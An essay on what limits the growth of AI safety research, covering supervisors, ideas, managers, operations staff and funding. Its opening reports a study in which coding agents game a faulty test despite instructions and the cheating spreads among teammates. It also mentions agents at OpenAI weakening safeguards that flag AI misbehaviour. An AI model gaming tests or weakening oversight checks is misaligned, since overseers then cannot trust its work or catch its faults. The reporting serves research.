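Agents can pass a test without doing the work properly, which researchers call reward hacking. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) tested agents on programming problems in which one test was faulty, so only code that cheated could pass it. The instructions forbade cheating. An honest agent could submit correct code that failed the test, or report the fault.

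When agents worked alone, 7% of them cheated. In teams, agents could read a shared record of their teammates' code. When the record showed that a teammate's cheat had been accepted, 94% of the agents who saw it also cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work.

An AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, but cheating still spread among the agents. Fifty-nine of the 172 agents who saw a cheat in the record went on to cheat, even though the record labelled nearly all the cheats as rejected. A lead who rejects bad work but leaves it where other agents can read it may therefore get more bad work.

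Some remedies take little expert time. In one experiment, 61 of 80 agents cheated after seeing a teammate do so. That fell to 12 when an honest agent posted a warning about the faulty test, and to two after a second warning. Warnings were much less effective once the cheat was recorded as accepted. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on a new problem 70% of the time in the same conversation, but only 39% of the time when a fresh agent took over using the first one's notes. The choice of model also mattered, since Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

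Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every task was a programming problem with one faulty test, so a lead can't use the percentages to predict how often her own agents will cheat. She still has reason to check the tests themselves, because an automated check that accepts one cheat can cause many more.

Mistakes by agents can be especially harmful in safety work. EconoTimes reports that two coding agents inside OpenAI weakened safeguards meant to flag bad behaviour by AI. A lead who missed a change like that would be less likely to catch later ones.

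Checking takes the least human effort when a computer can do it, as with Resolution's translation of Hironaka's theorem into Lean. Other results need more of it. OpenAI released a large set of mathematical results by an internal model on October 6. The next day, it withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised 14 others, according to The Rundown AI.

### Hobbhahn's $100 million grants

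Agents also give funders a way to buy research labour without hiring many people. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, who thinks very advanced AI may be close, proposed this in *There should be $100M grants to automate AI safety*. A team would build a pipeline of agents, show that it produces more safety as it gets more money, and receive a larger grant each time it succeeded:

| Step | Total grant | Computing and use of AI models | Staff and overheads |
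|---|---|---|---|
| Show that the pipeline could scale | $5 million | $3 million | $2 million |
| Extend the results | $14 million | $10 million | $4 million |
| Run it at full scale | $108 million | $100 million | $8 million |

Spending on computing rises about 33-fold from the first step to the last, while spending on staff and overheads rises only fourfold. At a hypothetical cost of $400,000 per employee, $8 million pays for 20 people. Spending the whole $108 million on staff would mean hiring 270 people, including 54 supervisors if each directed four juniors. Hobbhahn thought the last two steps might be only a few months apart, and nobody could find and train that many people in that time.

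The funder and the team would agree on a measure of safety in advance. For example, they might count the signs of seriously harmful aims that the pipeline finds inside a model, provided that a human expert judges them to be real and varied. The agents or the team could learn to raise the count without making anything safer. Hobbhahn acknowledged this risk and said the funder should probably stop the programme if that happened.

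The expert's time could also become a limit. If the pipeline found one such sign for every $10,000 and the expert took half an hour to judge each, the first grant would require 150 hours of judging and the last would require 5,000, or more than two years of full-time work. The expert could instead judge a random sample of 400 in 200 hours, which would show what share were real to within about five percentage points. That would be enough to decide whether to keep funding the pipeline, but the sample could miss the most important discovery.

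One reader objected that $100 million was a large share of all funding for reducing AI risk, so a team would have to solve a large share of the problem to score well. That objection has weakened as Coefficient Giving's commitments have grown. Another reader feared that each organization would work in isolation to raise its own score.

Hobbhahn expected the approach to work best for systems that monitor AI agents, because a team can plant failures in records of the agents' behaviour and count how many the monitor catches. He was least sure about conceptual research. In his experience, models were surprisingly bad at coming up with good ideas about subjects he knew well, and seemed to give any answer rather than look for a good one.

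### When carrying out experiments gets cheap

The researcher David Africa (2026), in *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?*, argued in March that carrying out experiments would soon be cheap, so the field would run short of people who can frame problems and judge which ones matter. He divided research into four kinds:

| Kind of work | Example | Africa's forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Specified tasks | Run a standard set of tests on a new model | Almost fully automated within 6 to 12 months |
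| Open-ended work in one area | Design a new test for flattery | Agents might do much of the experimental work by mid-2027, but theory could take longer |
| Formalization | Define deception precisely enough to test for it | Perhaps twice as fast with AI help, with no larger change within 18 months |
| Strategic judgement | Decide which research directions deserve people | Probably the last to be automated |

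Much of a mentor's work in scoping a project is formalizing the problem. An AI can suggest 20 ways to define a problem, but Africa thought a person would still have to judge which definition captured the original worry. Three of the five research agendas he was considering still lacked the right precise questions. He therefore advised against hiring or funding people mainly to carry out experiments. He wanted funders to look for researchers with good judgement and pay for tools that would let those researchers direct more work.

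Africa's forecast has held up only in part. In October, agents at OpenAI still needed help with more than half of the two-to-four-hour tasks, though many of those were probably less clearly specified than Africa's first kind of task, and his 12-month forecast period doesn't end until March 2027. AI progress in open-ended mathematics may have been faster than he expected. He noted that the best model solved 37.5% of the hardest level of FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark, and QbitAI reported in September that GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on a revised version.

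Judgement may also stop being scarce sooner than Africa thought. The Rundown AI reports that OpenAI's researchers credited people with the GPT-6 Astra ideas they discussed, but said Codex had helped to produce key insights for its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. One researcher had "no confidence" that people would keep their advantage in ideas. Africa had allowed for sudden jumps, especially if someone found a better way to check alignment claims.

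### Fewer juniors now, fewer supervisors later

Agents currently seem to help experienced people most. The employers MATS Research interviewed in late 2025 said senior engineers noticed when an agent's code was badly designed and told it what to fix. Junior engineers often accepted the code and built tangled programs that somebody later had to rewrite. This is a problem for the arrangement in which two juniors run the agents, because the lead might have to recheck far more than one result in four. Agents have improved a lot since then, so their unchecked code may now do less damage, but juniors still have to learn to recognize a bad experiment.

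The employers expected that within two to five years they would need fewer juniors to carry out technical work. John Teichman, who did the interviews, added that AI companies still wanted iterators but increasingly looked for those with exceptional research taste. People usually develop that taste by doing the kind of work that AI agents are taking over.

In the hypothetical field of 100 supervisors, cutting juniors per supervisor from four to two would halve growth, from 33% to 17% a year. After five years the field would have about 216 supervisors instead of 421. Each employer might still prefer agents, just as each prefers to hire people someone else has trained.

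Agents could make up for this if they helped juniors learn faster. With agents running the experiments, a junior might finish a project every month instead of every three months, and so see the results of three times as many choices. If that cut the average training time from three years to one and a half, two juniors per supervisor would produce as many new supervisors as four do now. But the juniors would have to choose some of the projects themselves, and an experienced person would still have to tell them when they had misread the results.

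The effect of losing junior posts also depends on how soon agents acquire good judgement. If agents can choose and assess research projects within three years, the field may not need the supervisors it failed to train. If they can't, the field will have many more experiments to direct and fewer people who know how to direct them. An employer unsure which will happen has a reason to keep hiring some juniors, even when agents could do the same tasks with less of a lead's time.

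## Objections: is supervision the limit at all?

Supervision is the limit only if there is useful work for newcomers to do and all they lack is people to direct them. Some critics doubt that the work is useful. Others think the field could easily find more managers, or that it lacks something else.

### Too few ideas worth assigning

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, argued in *The Field of AI Alignment* (2024) that most researchers in the field choose "problems which are easy, rather than problems which are plausible bottlenecks" to human survival. He compared them to a drunk who looks for his keys under a streetlight because the light is better there.

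He illustrates this with two imaginary newcomers. Alice spends a few months on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem in the Alignment Research Center's contest. She comes to understand why it is hard, sees that she is getting nowhere and moves to another subject. Bob spends the same months on debate between AIs and produces small but tangible results. He feels he is making progress, so he carries on, and funders keep paying him because they can easily see his progress, but not whether it matters. As this repeats, people like Bob come to make up most of the field.

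Wentworth also thinks newcomers turn away from the hardest part of a problem within seconds of noticing it, because they can't see where to start. They then work on an easier version and find a reason to think it will help.

If Wentworth is right, more supervision could make things worse. A research manager who helps fellows plan, finish on time and present their results would give Bob even more to show his funders. Wentworth would rather recruit people with roughly the ability of a "physics postdoc", and thinks they should form a community mostly separate from the current field. He has tried training people instead, and concluded that nothing replaces years of technical study.

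Wentworth asks readers to take his low opinion of current research as given, and refers them to other posts for the arguments. Many researchers don't share that opinion. Some expect the next few generations of AI to help with the harder problems, so they think it is useful to learn how to test and control those systems now. Wentworth regards this argument as one of the excuses people make for avoiding the hard part. Some people may use it that way, but the argument could still be correct.

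A better reply is that nobody can tell which research directions lead nowhere until someone has tried them, so a field short of good ideas may need more people exploring. But exploring still requires people who can recognize a promising direction. Those are the same people who lack time to supervise, so a shortage of ideas is hard to separate from a shortage of supervision.

UK AISI shortlisted 101 proposals for its Alignment Project, so there is no general shortage of proposals that experts consider worth a closer look. Wentworth could answer that these experts share the field's preference for tractable problems.

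A funder could investigate this fairly cheaply. It could ask 30 research leads to list the projects they would give a competent junior researcher tomorrow, then have a panel grade the lists without knowing who wrote them. The panel should include critics such as Wentworth. Supervision would be the limit if the average lead had four approved projects and time to supervise only one, while ideas would be the limit if most leads had spare time and no approved project. The critics might reject nearly everything the other graders accept, in which case people would have to agree on what counts as useful research before they could agree on whether supervision or ideas are the limit.

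### Managers from outside the field

Universities and companies employ many people who know how to run a team. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* explains why AI safety organizations seldom hire them for senior operations jobs. The organizations want someone both experienced and committed to the cause, but they mostly find "well-aligned juniors or unaligned seniors." They seem to face the same choice in most other roles.

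The second requirement can greatly shrink the supply. Suppose 1,000 experienced managers would consider a job in AI safety, and 200 of them know enough about machine learning to manage researchers. If one in 20 of those 200 already cares a lot about catastrophic risks from AI, an employer who requires that concern has ten candidates instead of 200. On this view, employers have created much of the shortage.

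How much AI safety organizations would lose by no longer requiring a background in the field depends on how fast outsiders can learn. Some leaders of these organizations think a capable senior professional needs only weeks to understand the field well enough for most management and operations jobs, whereas a junior needs years to acquire professional judgement. One organization hired someone with no background in AI safety to deal with outside institutions, and was very pleased with the hire.

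*A proposed strategy to attract competent, experienced talent* suggests recruiting experienced people through about a week of reading and a weekend workshop. It argues that fellowships don't suit people with established careers, who would have to leave a job and take a large pay cut for three months with no promise of work afterwards. It recommends finding people by their track record and inviting them. The organizers of one such event, Praxis, used competition results to identify the best debaters of the past decade, though good debaters aren't necessarily good managers. They brought the debaters together for two days of talks, then helped those who were interested apply for jobs.

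Employers may also overlook suitable outsiders. They fill many of these jobs through personal connections, and a hiring manager who has only worked in AI safety may not know how to judge a career in government or consulting. Outsiders may not know the field's vocabulary, which can make them seem less committed than they are. One reader of *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* objected to its claim that almost no pools of experienced fieldbuilders exist elsewhere. The reader pointed out that the environmental movement has been organizing people for more than a century, and that the Sierra Club alone has about four million members.

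AI companies already draw on people from outside the safety field for some safety work. MATS Research found that these companies rely heavily on their own engineers to build safety measures into products, because those engineers know the company's systems and the work is hard to learn anywhere else.

A commenter on the proposed strategy doubted that a week's preparation would be enough for many jobs. He also thought that a difficult route into the field usefully selects for committed people, though he recognized that it excludes some with families to support. Commitment is useful mainly where nobody can easily check a person's judgement. For example, a manager who doesn't understand why a risk matters might favour a project that will get published over one that would reduce the risk.

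The objection is therefore much stronger for people managers than for research leads. Someone who has managed engineers for ten years can discuss a junior employee's workload and career without a theory of AI risk, as long as a research lead chooses the experiments. Google DeepMind separates the two jobs, which makes it easier to employ such a person. Hiring outsiders as research leads is riskier, and the mathematicians who visit Jacob Tsimerman's institute in 2027 will provide some evidence of how well it can work.

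An employer could test the easier case by hiring several outside managers and recording how much of the research leads' time they need. Suppose each manager saves a lead six hours a week. If by the third month the lead spends one hour a week explaining the field to the manager, the employer has gained a net five hours a week and should stop insisting on prior commitment. If the lead still spends six, the employer has gained nothing. The employer should also check after a year how many of the outside managers remain.

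### Operations staff

Some organizations think the scarcest people are programme managers, recruiters, chiefs of staff and heads of operations. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* distinguishes "hard" operations, such as finance and law, from "soft" operations, such as managing a fellowship. Organizations can usually hire accountants and lawyers from outside the field, but for soft operations they usually want people who already know it, and senior candidates are especially hard to find.

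An unfilled senior operations post can stop a research team from growing. Suppose an organization has three research leads but no head of operations, so each lead spends eight hours a week on recruitment, visas, contracts and office problems. A head of operations who took on three-quarters of that work would free 18 hours a week across the three leads. If a junior researcher needs three hours of supervision a week, the leads could supervise six more. The organization should therefore hire a head of operations first, even though observers would probably describe it as short of supervisors.

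The field trains far fewer people for operations and programme work than for research. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* estimates that 2,000 to 2,500 people will complete research fellowships in 2026. The Generator Residency, which Kairos and Constellation started that summer for future operations and programme staff, planned to take 15 to 30. The organizers of the university AI safety groups that Kairos supports would be natural recruits, but most of them want to become researchers.

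Many advertisements for these jobs attract hundreds of applicants, almost none of whom meet the employer's expectations. That could mean good candidates are rary, or that employers expect too much, as they may with managers. The shortage also varies between organizations. The head of one small research organization did not consider it serious, having filled the last vacancy through a referral. Organizations that train generalists also have an interest in saying that generalists are scarce, as MATS does with researchers.

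If operations staff were the main limit, organizations should hire researchers noticeably faster in the six months after filling a senior operations post than in the six months before. But a growing organization might hire both at once even if operations staff weren't the main limit, so it would also help if the leads kept diaries of their working time. A head of operations could free much more time for supervision if the leads spend 15 hours a week on administration than if they spend two.

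### Money and hiring limits

Funding as a whole is growing fast. *ai safety funder bulletin*, a mid-2026 guide to funders, reports that Macroscopic, a Swiss nonprofit, planned to give up to $100 million in 2026, more than triple its previous giving. Longview Philanthropy, which advises large donors, had directed a total of $266 million to reducing AI risk since 2018, up from $89 million six months earlier.

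But very little of this reaches individuals and new groups. Macroscopic finds most of its grantees itself and doesn't answer most proposals. The Long-Term Future Fund, which paid for Marius Hobbhahn's first safety research, makes grants of $5,000 to $200,000. It was looking for new leaders in April, and its funding may be delayed, according to the guide. An independent researcher can therefore be short of money while Coefficient Giving has more than it can spend.

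That shortage is partly a shortage of staff. The Long-Term Future Fund has historically given about $6 million a year in 100 to 200 grants, with part-time staff who add up to roughly one full-time job. If they work 1,800 hours a year in total and make 150 grants, they have 12 hours per grant, including the time spent rejecting other applicants. Coefficient Giving expected a new grantmaker to give out at least $30 million in the first year, five times the fund's yearly total. Another commenter in the argument over grantmakers, Jay K, explained that the legal and administrative costs of grantmaking depend on the number of grants, not their size. So a funder that wants to give a lot of money with few staff will neglect small applicants, even good ones.

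Government bodies lack resources too. According to Founders Pledge, regulators have the authority to test the most advanced models but not yet the means to test for the right risks. The UK, US and EU bodies rely on outside experts even for their basic duties. Donors can pay for some of that outside work, and Founders Pledge made five grants in the first half of 2026 to help meet such needs.

Other teams have both money and supervisors but can't hire. Some of the larger organizations in the late-2025 MATS Research interviews clearly had the capacity to grow, but internal rules on headcount prevented it. A team with five leads who could each direct six people has room for 30, but if the company allows it only 20, neither a donation nor another research manager would fill the other ten places. Somebody with authority over the budget has to change the limit. A fellowship can get around it for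 a while, because fellows aren't employees.

MATS Research didn't report how many organizations had this problem. Executives may also set a low limit because they doubt that a team can absorb more people, in which case the limit reflects a shortage of supervision rather than a separate constraint. The best evidence would come from teams whose limits rise. If they fill the new posts within a few months and the juniors do good work, the limit was holding them back, whereas posts that stay open for a year would mean that something else was restricting growth.

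### Scher's four combinations

Most evidence about the field's limits, including MATS Research's, consists of interviews and statements by people who are recruiting. MATS Research described its own findings as "not a quantitative study". *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, the fullest review, depends heavily on what Coefficient Giving's grantmakers, Ryan Kidd and MATS have published. Its author, who had been in the field for four months, could not find a reliable estimate of how many people worked in AI safety in 2026, or solid evidence that the field had too few founders.

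Aaron Scher raised a more basic problem in July 2026, in a comment on the appeal for grantmakers that Luke Muehlhauser had posted as lukeprog. Scher noted that nearly everyone thinks they need more capacity, and asked when a funder would ever say that it had enough grantmakers. He set out four situations:

| | Many strong applicants | Few strong applicants |
|---|---|---|
| **Little money** | A: Grantmakers are important for choosing among applicants, but the field may not need many | C: Grantmakers should perhaps do the work themselves, find applicants or raise money |
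| **Plenty of money** | B: Existing grantmakers can accept most proposals, though extra staff could help them avoid harmful ones | D: It isn't obvious what grantmakers should do, and perhaps they should move to other work |

Scher thought D was closest to the situation in 2026. Jay K suggested it might be B, depending partly on how useful one thinks it is to fund many partial safeguards. He added that even with many strong applicants, funders can't simply lower their standards, because donors restrict what their money can pay for and a bad grant can damage a funder's reputation.

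The table doesn't include supervisors, so it can't distinguish between the explanations. Strong applicants might be few in situation D because nobody has had time to train them, because employers reject capable outsiders, or because the field has no convincing projects to offer.

Scher said Coefficient Giving might have an internal "production function", a formula for how much good work comes from a given combination of money, applicants and grantmakers. He thought that without one, people should be sceptical when grantmakers say they need more staff.

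The choice of formula matters a great deal. In the simplest kind, nothing can substitute for anything else:

output = the smallest of (juniors the money can pay for, juniors the supervisors can direct, good applicants)

If there is money for 600 juniors, supervision for 400 and a supply of 900 good applicants, the field can use 400. A more flexible formula lets each input make up for some of the others, for example:

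output = supervisors^0.5 × applicants^0.3 × money^0.2

The exponents are invented, but they give supervision the largest effect.

| What doubles | Gain if nothing can substitute | Gain with the flexible formula |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisors | 50%, after which money runs short | 41% |
| Good applicants | 0% | 23% |
| Money | 0% | 15% |

Supervision is a binding constraint only under the first formula. Under the second, it is the most valuable input, but extra money still helps, perhaps because it pays for computing, better tools or a research manager. How hard each input is to increase then matters too. If funders could double the money within a year but raise the number of supervisors by only 10%, the money would add 15% to output and the supervisors about 5%. So even if supervisors are the scarcest people in the field, someone could still do more good by donating.

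### Studies that would identify the limit

The most direct test would give research managers to a random half of, say, 40 research leads from a group of organizations. Each lead would take on as many juniors as they could direct well for six months, and outside researchers would grade the results without knowing which teams had a manager. If the leads with managers direct six juniors instead of four and the work is as good, planning and troubleshooting were using up their time. If they stay at four because they have no more projects to assign, the shortage is in ideas or scoping.

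This study could be small. If the number of juniors typically varies by about two from one lead to another, 16 leads in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting an increase from four to six. Detecting a change in the amount of research produced would require a much larger study. Fellows at MATS guessed that research managers helped them get 18% more done. If output typically varies from team to team by half the average, detecting a difference that small would require more than 120 teams in each group.

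Researchers could also follow organizations after large grants, including the ones to Redwood Research and Resolution. Every six months they would record how much money each organization had left, how many staff it had, how many of them supervised others and how long positions stayed vacant. If money was the limit, staff numbers should jump soon after the grant arrives. If supervision was the limit, staff numbers should grow only as fast as the number of people able to supervise, and unspent money should build up.

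Successful organizations attract large grants, so measuring what the grants achieved requires a comparison with similar applicants who didn't get one. The Alignment Project funded 60 of its 101 shortlisted proposals, leaving 41 near misses. The weakest funded proposals and the strongest unfunded ones were probably about equally good, so any later difference between them would mostly reflect the grants. If the unfunded applicants found money elsewhere, the comparison would understate the grants' effect.

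A larger change in funding may arrive in 2027. James Pollard of the Associated Press reported in November 2026 that many Anthropic employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until the spring. Kumar Garg, the president of Renaissance Philanthropy, warned that "deploying philanthropic capital is hard." A sudden increase in funding would be a useful test of whether supervision is the limit, because the number of experienced supervisors can't change nearly as fast. But nobody knows how large the increase will be. Canelakes (2026) explains in *'Voluntary, revocable'* that the founders can withdraw their pledge and that its value depends on Anthropic's share price.

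Comparing vacancies with pay would help show whether suitable people exist but want more pay than employers offer. Suppose an organization advertises for a research lead at $250,000 a year, finds nobody acceptable in six months and raises the offer to $400,000. If a manager from another industry takes the job, the original pay was too low. If the post stays empty, either very few suitable people exist or the hiring bar is too high. If the organization hires a lead from another safety group, that group now has a vacancy instead. Employers already know what they offered, how long each post stayed open and where the new person worked before, so they could answer much of this question by pooling their records.
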